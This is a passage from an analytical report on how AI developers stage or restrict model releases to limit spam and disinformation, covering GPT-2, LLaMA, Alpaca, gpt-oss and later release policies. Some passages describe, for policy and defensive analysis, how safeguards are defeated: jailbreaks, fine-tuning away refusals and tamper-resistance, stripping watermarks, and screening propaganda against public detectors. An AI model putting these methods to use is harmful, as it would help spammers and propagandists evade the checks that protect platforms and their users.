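| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text | 6.91 |

The Cornell team was one of four university groups with early access to the larger versions. A group at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, one at the University of Oregon studied bias, and one at the University of Texas studied detection. OpenAI watched public online forums. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, it concentrated on people with limited or moderate skills and resources because well-funded state groups are much harder to observe.

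The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They showed that extremists could do this but did not show that any had.

OpenAI's detector correctly identified about 95% of the largest model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. To see why, suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and a language model wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the machine-written ones but also flag 49,500 written by people, so about five out of six flagged posts would be written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven flagged posts would be.

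OpenAI said it released the full GPT-2 model because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, only talk of it. The largest version's output was also only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. Doubling the weights from 355 million to 774 million had raised the credibility score by 0.65, while doubling them again added 0.19. OpenAI also expected that publishing the weights would help researchers detect GPT-2's output. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI wanted to finish the staged release as a test case for future developers.

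### The people who copied it

OpenAI admitted from the start that others could reproduce GPT-2. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had done so, though VentureBeat reported five. Shevlane interviewed several of the people involved, along with OpenAI staff, for *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis on how AI researchers control access to their work.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, spent about 200 hours making a copy of GPT-2. Google gave him free use of its chips, worth around $43,000 by his estimate, and he paid another €600 to €800 himself (*Replicating GPT2–1.5B*). In June he announced that he would publish the weights on July 1 unless somebody talked him out of it. He thought OpenAI was hoarding information, and the secrecy had made copying the model more exciting.

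OpenAI staff spent an hour explaining the possible dangers to Leahy, which weakened some of his beliefs, but he still leaned toward publishing his model. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then persuaded him to keep it private. Shlegeris thought GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but argued that researchers should be able to delay a release over safety concerns without being ridiculed, because one day somebody would build something truly dangerous.

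The model also turned out to be poor. In his *Addendum*, Leahy reported its perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy 109. Leahy doubted that the copy wrote better than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Commenters on *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum discussion of the episode, debated whether his restraint was therefore only symbolic. He agreed that it was, though he still thought his copy could save others computing time.

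Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had more success. On August 22, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million version, they published a 1.5-billion-weight copy that performed about as well as the original on most of their tests. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues estimated that training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided free. They argued that many others could do the same, so withholding the model would not keep it from attackers, and that defenders needed large models to detect generated text. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have trained one for under $10,000.

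In September, the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model called CTRL, which let users specify the style of the text, such as that of a conspiracy forum. Salesforce's researchers consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, but not OpenAI's policy team.

According to Gokaslan, Google was generous because it wanted researchers to publish work that relied on its chips, and its rival Nvidia was writing code to make similar models easy to train on Nvidia's chips. A developer that tries to slow a model's spread may therefore be working against companies that profit from helping people copy it.

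### How well GPT-2 met the conditions

Staging delayed access to the full model. Shevlane calls it a partial success and estimates that a malicious actor had to wait four to seven months before downloading something similar. Several companies cooperated by holding back their own models. Hugging Face withheld its larger model until OpenAI released its own. AI21 Labs did the same, despite thinking that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of fake news. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and published the code but not the weights. Shevlane argues that companies can follow a norm like this more easily than universities because their managers can block a publication.

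The condition that no rival publish an equivalent model therefore held until late August. After that, similar abilities were publicly available even though OpenAI was still withholding its largest model. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the largest one.

The smaller releases were a poor test of whether the full model would cause harm. The 124-million-parameter version wrote much less coherent text than the full model, so a spammer who ignored it might still have wanted the full one. The 774-million-parameter version was the most informative stage because its text was nearly as credible as the full model's, but it had been public for only 11 weeks when OpenAI released the full model. The Cornell survey was more useful here than the search for misuse, because researchers could measure credibility at each size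 without waiting for someone to misuse the model.

OpenAI's monitoring was limited. It could see public forums but not private ones, and it could not see what people did with weights they had downloaded. In April 2019, a member of its policy team warned a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

More outside researchers could have helped, but OpenAI chose only a few partners and restricted what some could do. Rowan Zellers, at the University of Washington, found the access too limited for his research. His team built its own model, Grover, to write fake news and learn to detect it. The team withheld the largest version at first but published the training code, which the Brown students then adapted. The students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access. OpenAI's caution about sharing the model thus helped produce the copies that ended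 the delay.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, recommends that a neutral board choose who receives early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they wrote a critical report. A board could also have admitted more of the researchers who ended up making copies, though each extra copy of the weights would have increased the chance of a leak.

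During GPT-2's staged release, researchers did some defensive work, including the release of sample GPT-2 outputs and detectors from Grover and OpenAI. None of this work gave platforms a reliable way to identify generated text, so at best the staged release gave researchers a head start on a problem they did not solve in time.

### Rehearsal or publicity

People who shared Shlegeris's view saw the GPT-2 release as practice for later models. OpenAI staff told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic and that they wanted to change publishing habits before more dangerous models arrived. Some evidence suggests they succeeded. Besides the companies that copied OpenAI's schedule, Google and Microsoft withheld the weights of large language models in early 2020. After a dinner on publication norms in March 2019, a leader at one large laboratory set out to consider adding a check for malicious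 uses to its review process.

Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and VentureBeat reported complaints that withholding GPT-2 hurt scientists who could not afford to reproduce it. Some researchers were also annoyed that journalists had tried the model before they could. The publicity accusation is hard to settle because, as Shevlane points out, any claim that a model is dangerously capable is also a claim to have built something impressive. OpenAI did care about the timing, because it had seen Google researchers write about generating long, realistic articles and wanted to frame the debate first. But it could have wanted attention for a new norm and still sincerely believed in it.

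A rehearsal also has drawbacks if the feared harm doesn't arrive when expected. Looking back on the decision in 2024, Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, drew a comparison with financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still lose money by getting the timing wrong (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Clark now sees a big problem in using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

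GPT-2's staged release seems more useful as practice for later releases than as protection against spam. The drawbacks of the nine-month delay were modest, but many researchers learned that an early warning could look foolish a year later, which may have made the next warning less credible.

### Why "no misuse found" settles little

OpenAI's finding of no misuse has at least three possible explanations. Supporters of staging can say that OpenAI prevented misuse by withholding the dangerous version, while critics can say that there was nothing to find. It is also possible that somebody misused GPT-2 without being noticed.

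Misuse after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model, would be a better test. None of the influence operations described earlier is known to have used GPT-2. However, GPT-3 was much better and arrived seven months after the full release, so operators had little time to adopt GPT-2 before it was obsolete. Operators can also be slow to adopt new models. The propaganda site DC Weekly switched to AI in September 2023, nearly two years after GPT-3 became available without a waiting list. If that delay is typical, nine months of monitoring would have been too short to detect misuse.

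The result is slightly more informative about premise 2, that cost was holding bad actors back. In February 2019, OpenAI found that the full GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. Musser's cost model requires only one in five, so the Brown students' free copy was already worth using, at least on those topics. A "reasonable" sample doesn't necessarily make the operator's point, and GPT-2 was hard to steer. Still, if writing costs had been a serious obstacle, some spammers would probably have experimented with GPT-2, and OpenAI was looking in the places where beginners talk.

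### From model sizes to approved users

In June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an API with a waiting list, and it never published the weights. It dropped the waiting list for developers in supported countries in November 2021, saying that progress on safety had made this possible.

Staging by user solved some of the problems with GPT-2's release. OpenAI could monitor use, and Shevlane found that it brought in outside researchers more easily. GPT-3 was also harder to copy, since estimates put its training cost at about a hundred times GPT-2's. In early 2022, EleutherAI, a group that Leahy had co-founded, released a model with 20 billion weights, still only about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

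Since then, the risks that lead companies to restrict a model have changed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally covered persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that persuasion risks "will be handled outside the Preparedness Framework". The company would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on using its models for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

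Fortune (2025) reported this as a decision to stop assessing models for persuasion before release. That goes a little further than OpenAI's wording, which doesn't rule out such tests. But none of the measures OpenAI named is a test before release, and persuasion no longer has a threshold that could prevent a model's release.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary spam does far less harm than that. An influence operation could conceivably cause that much harm by starting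 a war, but nobody has shown that better text makes this likely.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of security concerns, again not because of spam. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, reports that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. It gave access to a group of companies and organisations, among them Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling.

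Anthropic never planned to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, but WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes its longer-term aim of letting users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". So although Anthropic withheld this model, it released the capability in stages. By September 2026, the public could use Claude Fable 5.1. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes this as the same model as Claude Mythos 5.1, but with safeguards that refuse high-risk cybersecurity and life-science requests or pass them to another model. Mythos 5.1 relaxes these safeguards for vetted organisations.

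Staged release is much better suited to cybersecurity than to propaganda. Testers can count the vulnerabilities a model finds, and the companies with early access often maintain the software. Once a browser maker fixes a flaw and users install the update, attackers can't exploit it there, whichever model they use. No similar fix protects voters from a misleading article. Rivals still catch up within months, but that is enough time to fix many software flaws.

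### Whether spam and misinformation should still delay a release

Companies are right not to delay a model's release over its use for bulk text, because a spammer who had to wait six months for it would keep using free models, which already write well enough. Early access could help an email provider train its filters on the new model's output, but the provider would lose little by starting on the day of release.

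The evidence is less reassuring about persuasive conversation and about agents that run networks of fake accounts. In both cases, a better model might give operators capabilities that free models lack.

A developer can test for this without committing to a delay, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI had a reasonable case for removing persuasion from the risks that can stop a release, but a weaker one for replacing tests before release with monitoring afterwards. Monitoring can work for ChatGPT, where OpenAI sees what users do, but not in the same way for the open-weight gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released four months after changing its policy.

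## Publishing code, data and checkpoints

Developers also decide which parts of their work to publish. A team with a new training method could release any combination of a paper, the training code, the training text, checkpoints saved during training, the final weights and an online demo. These differ greatly in how useful they are to a spammer.

| Component | What it saves a bad actor | What it gives researchers and defenders |
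|---|---|---|
| Paper | Working out the method | A chance to check the claims and prepare for misuse |
| Training code | Programming time, for someone who wants to train a model | A way to repeat the work and find mistakes |
| Training data | Collecting and cleaning text | Evidence of where a model's errors and biases come from |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Very little, as they are mostly worse than the final model | A record of how abilities and faults develop |
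| Final weights | The whole cost of training, and any monitoring | Access to the model's internals, and unlimited samples for building detectors |
| Demo | Hardware and technical skill | Fault reports from people who can't run the model themselves |

An intermediate checkpoint saved before the developer trained the model to refuse harmful requests is more useful to a propagandist, because there are no refusals to remove. But people already give away many models with the refusals removed.

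Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but, as Tse and colleagues point out, keep the training data and code private. Spammers can therefore use the models, while researchers often lack the training text needed to trace a false claim to its source. Developers may have good reasons to withhold data, such as copyright or privacy, but withholding it does little to prevent spam.

### From closed to open

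Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, arranged the options along a range in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer announces | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged | Use more of the system as time passes | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney, which makes images |
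| API | Connect their own software to the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and modify the weights | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine the data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staging fits awkwardly in this list because it is a schedule for moving along the range. Developers can also gate a hosted, API or downloadable model by limiting it to people they approve. When Solaiman wrote in early 2023, most openly released language models had fewer than 6 billion weights, and large companies tended to keep bigger ones closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a more recent open release, has 2.8 trillion weights.

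*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's release from people's access to it, because someone may have permission to use a model but be unable to afford to run it. Access also depends on how easy the model is to use and whether it does what the user needs, such as writing in a particular language.

Like those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the weights of DeepSeek v3 are free but expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that the chips needed would cost at least $256,000. DeepSeek's own API charged $1.10 per million output tokens, so 10 million posts of 40 tokens would have cost $440, plus the cost of the prompts. A spammer with little money would have found it far easier to use the API, which was monitored, than to run the free weights.

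A paper on cheaper fine-tuning can widen access without releasing a model. Solaiman and colleagues include the cost of adapting a model in their framework. They warn that lowering this cost can enable harmful behaviour, but they don't estimate how much harm would follow.

### LLaMA and the limits of approval

In February 2023, Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Within days, the full model was on BitTorrent, where people download pieces of a file from one another's computers. There was no central server that Meta could shut down to withdraw it.

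Limiting downloads to approved people fails as soon as one of them passes the weights on. If each person has a 0.5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 10% for a group of 20 and 99% for a group of 1,000. A developer who gives a broad community access to the weights for study is therefore unlikely to keep them private for long.

In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about spam and fraud, among other harms. They reported that LLaMA would write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. They asked what risks Meta had assessed, whether it had tracked LLaMA's use in spam and fraud on its own platforms, and whether it had considered offering an API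 instead.

The note is weak evidence that the model helps scammers, because a scammer can write one in a minute without it. The senators wrote that it was "easy to imagine" LLaMA being used for spam, but gave no example. Their one example of real use in conversation was on Tinder, where people had used the model to write profiles and automate chats. That example now looks more significant than the note, because later romance scams depended on producing conversation at low cost.

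The senators had a stronger case when they criticised Meta's preparation. Meta should have expected a leak, and the senators found few details in its model card or paper about how it had tested for abuse or tried to prevent it. Offering the model only through an API would have avoided the leak, but researchers could not have examined the model's internals. The senators acknowledged in their letter that full access allows research that closed systems do not.

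Meta published a better model, Llama 2, later in 2023, so the leak gave spammers access to a model of this kind only a few months early. The best-documented propaganda network to run a Meta model, CopyCop, used Llama 3, which Meta had released deliberately.

### What Stanford published with Alpaca

Within weeks of LLaMA's release, a Stanford team turned the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot for under $600 (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, *Alpaca*, 2023). The team started with 175 human-written tasks and answers, then had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 more examples in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA on these took three hours on eight chips and cost under $100.

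In a blind comparison, five student authors then preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had helped build Alpaca, but the results suggested that a cheap copy could handle simple requests, including writing emails and social media posts.

The Alpaca team published its method, data and code, and put a demo online, but held back the weights while it asked Meta for guidance. The Stanford Alpaca code page later offered a "weight diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to the original LLaMA weights to get a working model. In principle, this limited Alpaca to people whom Meta had approved, but anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA's weights could do the same.

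Taori and colleagues argued that publishing the data, code and weights would add little risk once the method was public, because the method was simple. They were right about cost, since having these would save a spammer at most $600. The argument is weaker for skill, because someone who can't fine-tune a model may still be able to run a finished one.

The Alpaca team linked spam, fraud and disinformation specifically to the demo. As safeguards, they filtered harmful content with OpenAI's moderation service, watermarked the outputs, and banned commercial uses in the terms of use. They acknowledged that people could get around the filter and watermark by training their own models, or by running Alpaca's weights once they were public, but hoped to encourage good habits among developers.

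The team ended the Alpaca demo on March 21, eight days after announcing the model. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) gives the team's reasons as hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that Meta had already withdrawn the demo of another language model, Galactica, within three days, after people pointed out risks including disinformation.

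A demo is useful for finding problems because the developer can see what people ask and can shut the demo down if needed. But ending Alpaca's demo did little to stop determined spammers, since the code and data remained online. It mainly cut off people who lacked the hardware or skill to run the model themselves, including some who might have reported faults.

### Testing before the weights go out

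OpenAI did much more testing before it published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, but it concentrated on other harms. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes one test that covers disinformation, which combined forbidden requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On requests involving abuse, disinformation or hate, the larger model gave safe answers 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.2% for o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models.

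That score applies to the model with its refusals intact, and a propagandist could remove them. To estimate the worst case, OpenAI trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It asked outside experts to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. It did not train a copy for persuasion or fraud, which is consistent with its decision four months earlier to remove persuasion from its framework for severe risks.

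Testing for persuasion might not have changed OpenAI's decision. In the experiments described earlier, a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion weights was already about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a persuasive gpt-oss might have added little. OpenAI could have checked this by comparing gpt-oss with existing open models, as it did in biology, where it found that at least one came close to gpt-oss on most tests.

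In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab also used existing open models as the baseline for its Inkling models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes tests by outside organisations for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, weapons and cybersecurity risks, and loss of control. The company also fine-tuned the models to look for worst-case abilities, and concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. Spam could fall under general misuse, but a result for such a broad category would be little help in estimating how much more spam reaches people.

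DeepSeek's policy of December 3, 2026 gives persuasion a more prominent place. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that one of its four risk areas is harmful manipulation, including large-scale persuasion and deception. DeepSeek will approve a model's weights separately from its online service and test them without the filters that run on its servers. In each risk area, it will assign the model to one of three levels:

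| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Standard procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below leading closed ones | Extra risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented margin of safety |

This is a sensible way to apply marginal risk, because a model can be unremarkable overall but unusually persuasive. However, it has the rising baseline problem and relies on judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that the committee's members come from DeepSeek's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. The policy is two days old, so it is too early to tell whether DeepSeek will hold back a model it would otherwise have published.

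### Whom the restrictions bind

Developers can publish weights under a licence that bans particular uses, such as fraud or disinformation. The research project BigScience released its language model BLOOM under one of these, the Responsible AI License. Such a licence matters to a company that can be identified and has something to lose in court. But a spammer who is already breaking fraud laws is unlikely to worry about breaching a licence, and to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and pay for a lawsuit.

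Tse and colleagues cite research showing that people who modify a model and upload it again do not reliably keep the original restrictions. Someone could then download the new copy without knowing that the restrictions existed.

Hosting sites have more practical power, because they can require accounts, remove models and ban uploaders. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find models that break their rules, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. Researchers are developing ways to infer from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. These could help a site recognise a banned model uploaded under another name.

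Removing a model from a popular site makes it harder to find, which may put off casual users, but it doesn't affect copies already on other people's computers. Gpt-oss-120b, for instance, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Released weights cannot be recalled because a developer cannot identify everyone who has a copy, let alone make them delete it, and the files keep working without any contact with the developer.

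Someone who runs the weights privately can drop most watermarks, just as they can leave out the filters that Meta supplied with Llama 2. The watermark on Alpaca's demo depended on software separate from the model. At each step, a model's weights produce a probability for every possible next token, and other software picks one. With this kind of watermark, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. Someone who knows the rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, the test score for a text of T tokens with g green ones is

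z = (g − T/2) / (√T / 2)

A higher z means the count is less likely to be due to chance. If 140 tokens out of 200 are green, z is about 5.7, a score that fewer than one in ten million unmarked texts would reach. For a 40-token post with the same proportion of green tokens, z is only 2.5. About 8 in 1,000 unmarked posts would score at least that high, so a platform that checked a million human-written posts would wrongly flag around 8,000. Watermarks are therefore least reliable for the short comments that many influence operations produce.

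If the software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, a person who runs the weights privately can remove it by replacing that software. Developers can try to build the watermark into the weights instead, but users may be able to remove it by fine-tuning or editing the model. Text from a monitored service can also lose its watermark if a propagandist has an unmarked model reword it.

A published detector can help a platform decide which posts to investigate, even if it raises false alarms, as GPT-2's detector does. But someone running a spam or misinformation campaign can also check posts with it and publish only those it doesn't flag. They can't do this with a private detector that a platform trains on samples from the model.

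None of these measures removes the model's ability to write a convincing message. Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, and knowledge left out this way is hard to restore with a little fine-tuning. The same review of open problems found that filtering works better for broad areas of science than for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or whether a model refuses harmful requests. It would probably work even less well for spam, because writing a scam email takes the same skills as writing an ordinary one. A filter that removed every example of persuasive writing would also make the model bad at writing adverts, speeches and job applications.

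Training a model to resist tampering hasn't solved the problem. The review found that independent testers could usually undo such protections within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### For and against publishing weights

EleutherAI argues for openness because it wants researchers to have access to models and distrusts concentrated power. Some research is hard to do through an API. Researchers who study how a model works internally need its weights, and those who want to repeat an experiment need a model that stays the same. A company can change a hosted model without notice or cut off a critic's access. With downloaded weights, a hospital can also use a model while keeping patient records on its own computers, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt a model for themselves.

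In a 2023 report on highly capable models, Seger and colleagues argued that developers can get many of these benefits in safer ways. Developers can give auditors and researchers special access, release a model gradually, or let outsiders fine-tune it through an API. To spread influence more widely, they can give the public a say in how they govern a model, which publishing its weights does not guarantee. They can also withhold the weights at first and publish them later if the risks turn out to be small, but they can't reverse a release that goes badly.

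A problem with gated release is that someone has to choose who gets access. During GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI turned away students who wanted to study the model, and the students built their own copy. Solaiman and colleagues warn that selecting researchers by field can exclude people whose contributions nobody foresaw. Gated weights can also leak, as LLaMA's did, although access through an API avoids that problem.

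EleutherAI's argument about research access justifies giving weights to researchers, but not to the much larger general public. Its concern about concentrated power is a better argument for full publication, since companies and governments would otherwise decide who counted as a researcher. But a model that needs $256,000 worth of chips doesn't give an individual much power.

As with staged release, the choice depends on what free models can already do. EleutherAI's argument is therefore stronger when the concern is bulk spam, while Seger and colleagues' is stronger when a model has abilities that free models lack. Z.AI took the more cautious approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, although its concern was dual-use risk in general. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners tested the model first, and Z.AI published the weights only after widening access and finishing its safety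 evaluations.

### When the release is a method

Researchers can restrict who downloads a model, but they have fewer ways to control a published method for cheaper training, because anyone can read the paper and write the code themselves. Withholding the code still slows people down if the method is complicated, but it makes little difference for a method as simple as Alpaca's.

The authors can choose the default model in their code. A model that usually refuses to write propaganda would be a better default than one that rarely refuses, but a propagandist could switch models by changing a line or two. The default matters more for people who have no harmful purpose and keep the model that comes with the package.

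Researchers can also choose which data and checkpoints to publish. If a fine-tuning method works on mathematics problems, they can demonstrate it on those rather than with a persuasive chatbot. If the method is specifically for persuasion, they could publish average results and withhold the trained checkpoint and the conversations that persuaded people most. Others could repeat the work, but they would have to recruit their own participants, which would cost far more than the fine-tuning.

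Safeguards in the code can prevent accidents. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They could have the software mix examples of appropriate refusals into the training data by default and test the model again afterwards. A small company building a customer-service chatbot would then be less likely to remove the model's safeguards without noticing, though a spammer could turn these features off.

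The authors can also delay publication, but as with staged release, this helps only if somebody uses the time. If the paper's method makes ordinary fine-tuning 10% cheaper, email providers have nothing in particular to prepare for. If it lets a small model hold persuasive conversations that existing free models can't, the authors could give sample conversations to social media companies and dating apps a few months before publication. The companies could then test whether their systems would catch them.
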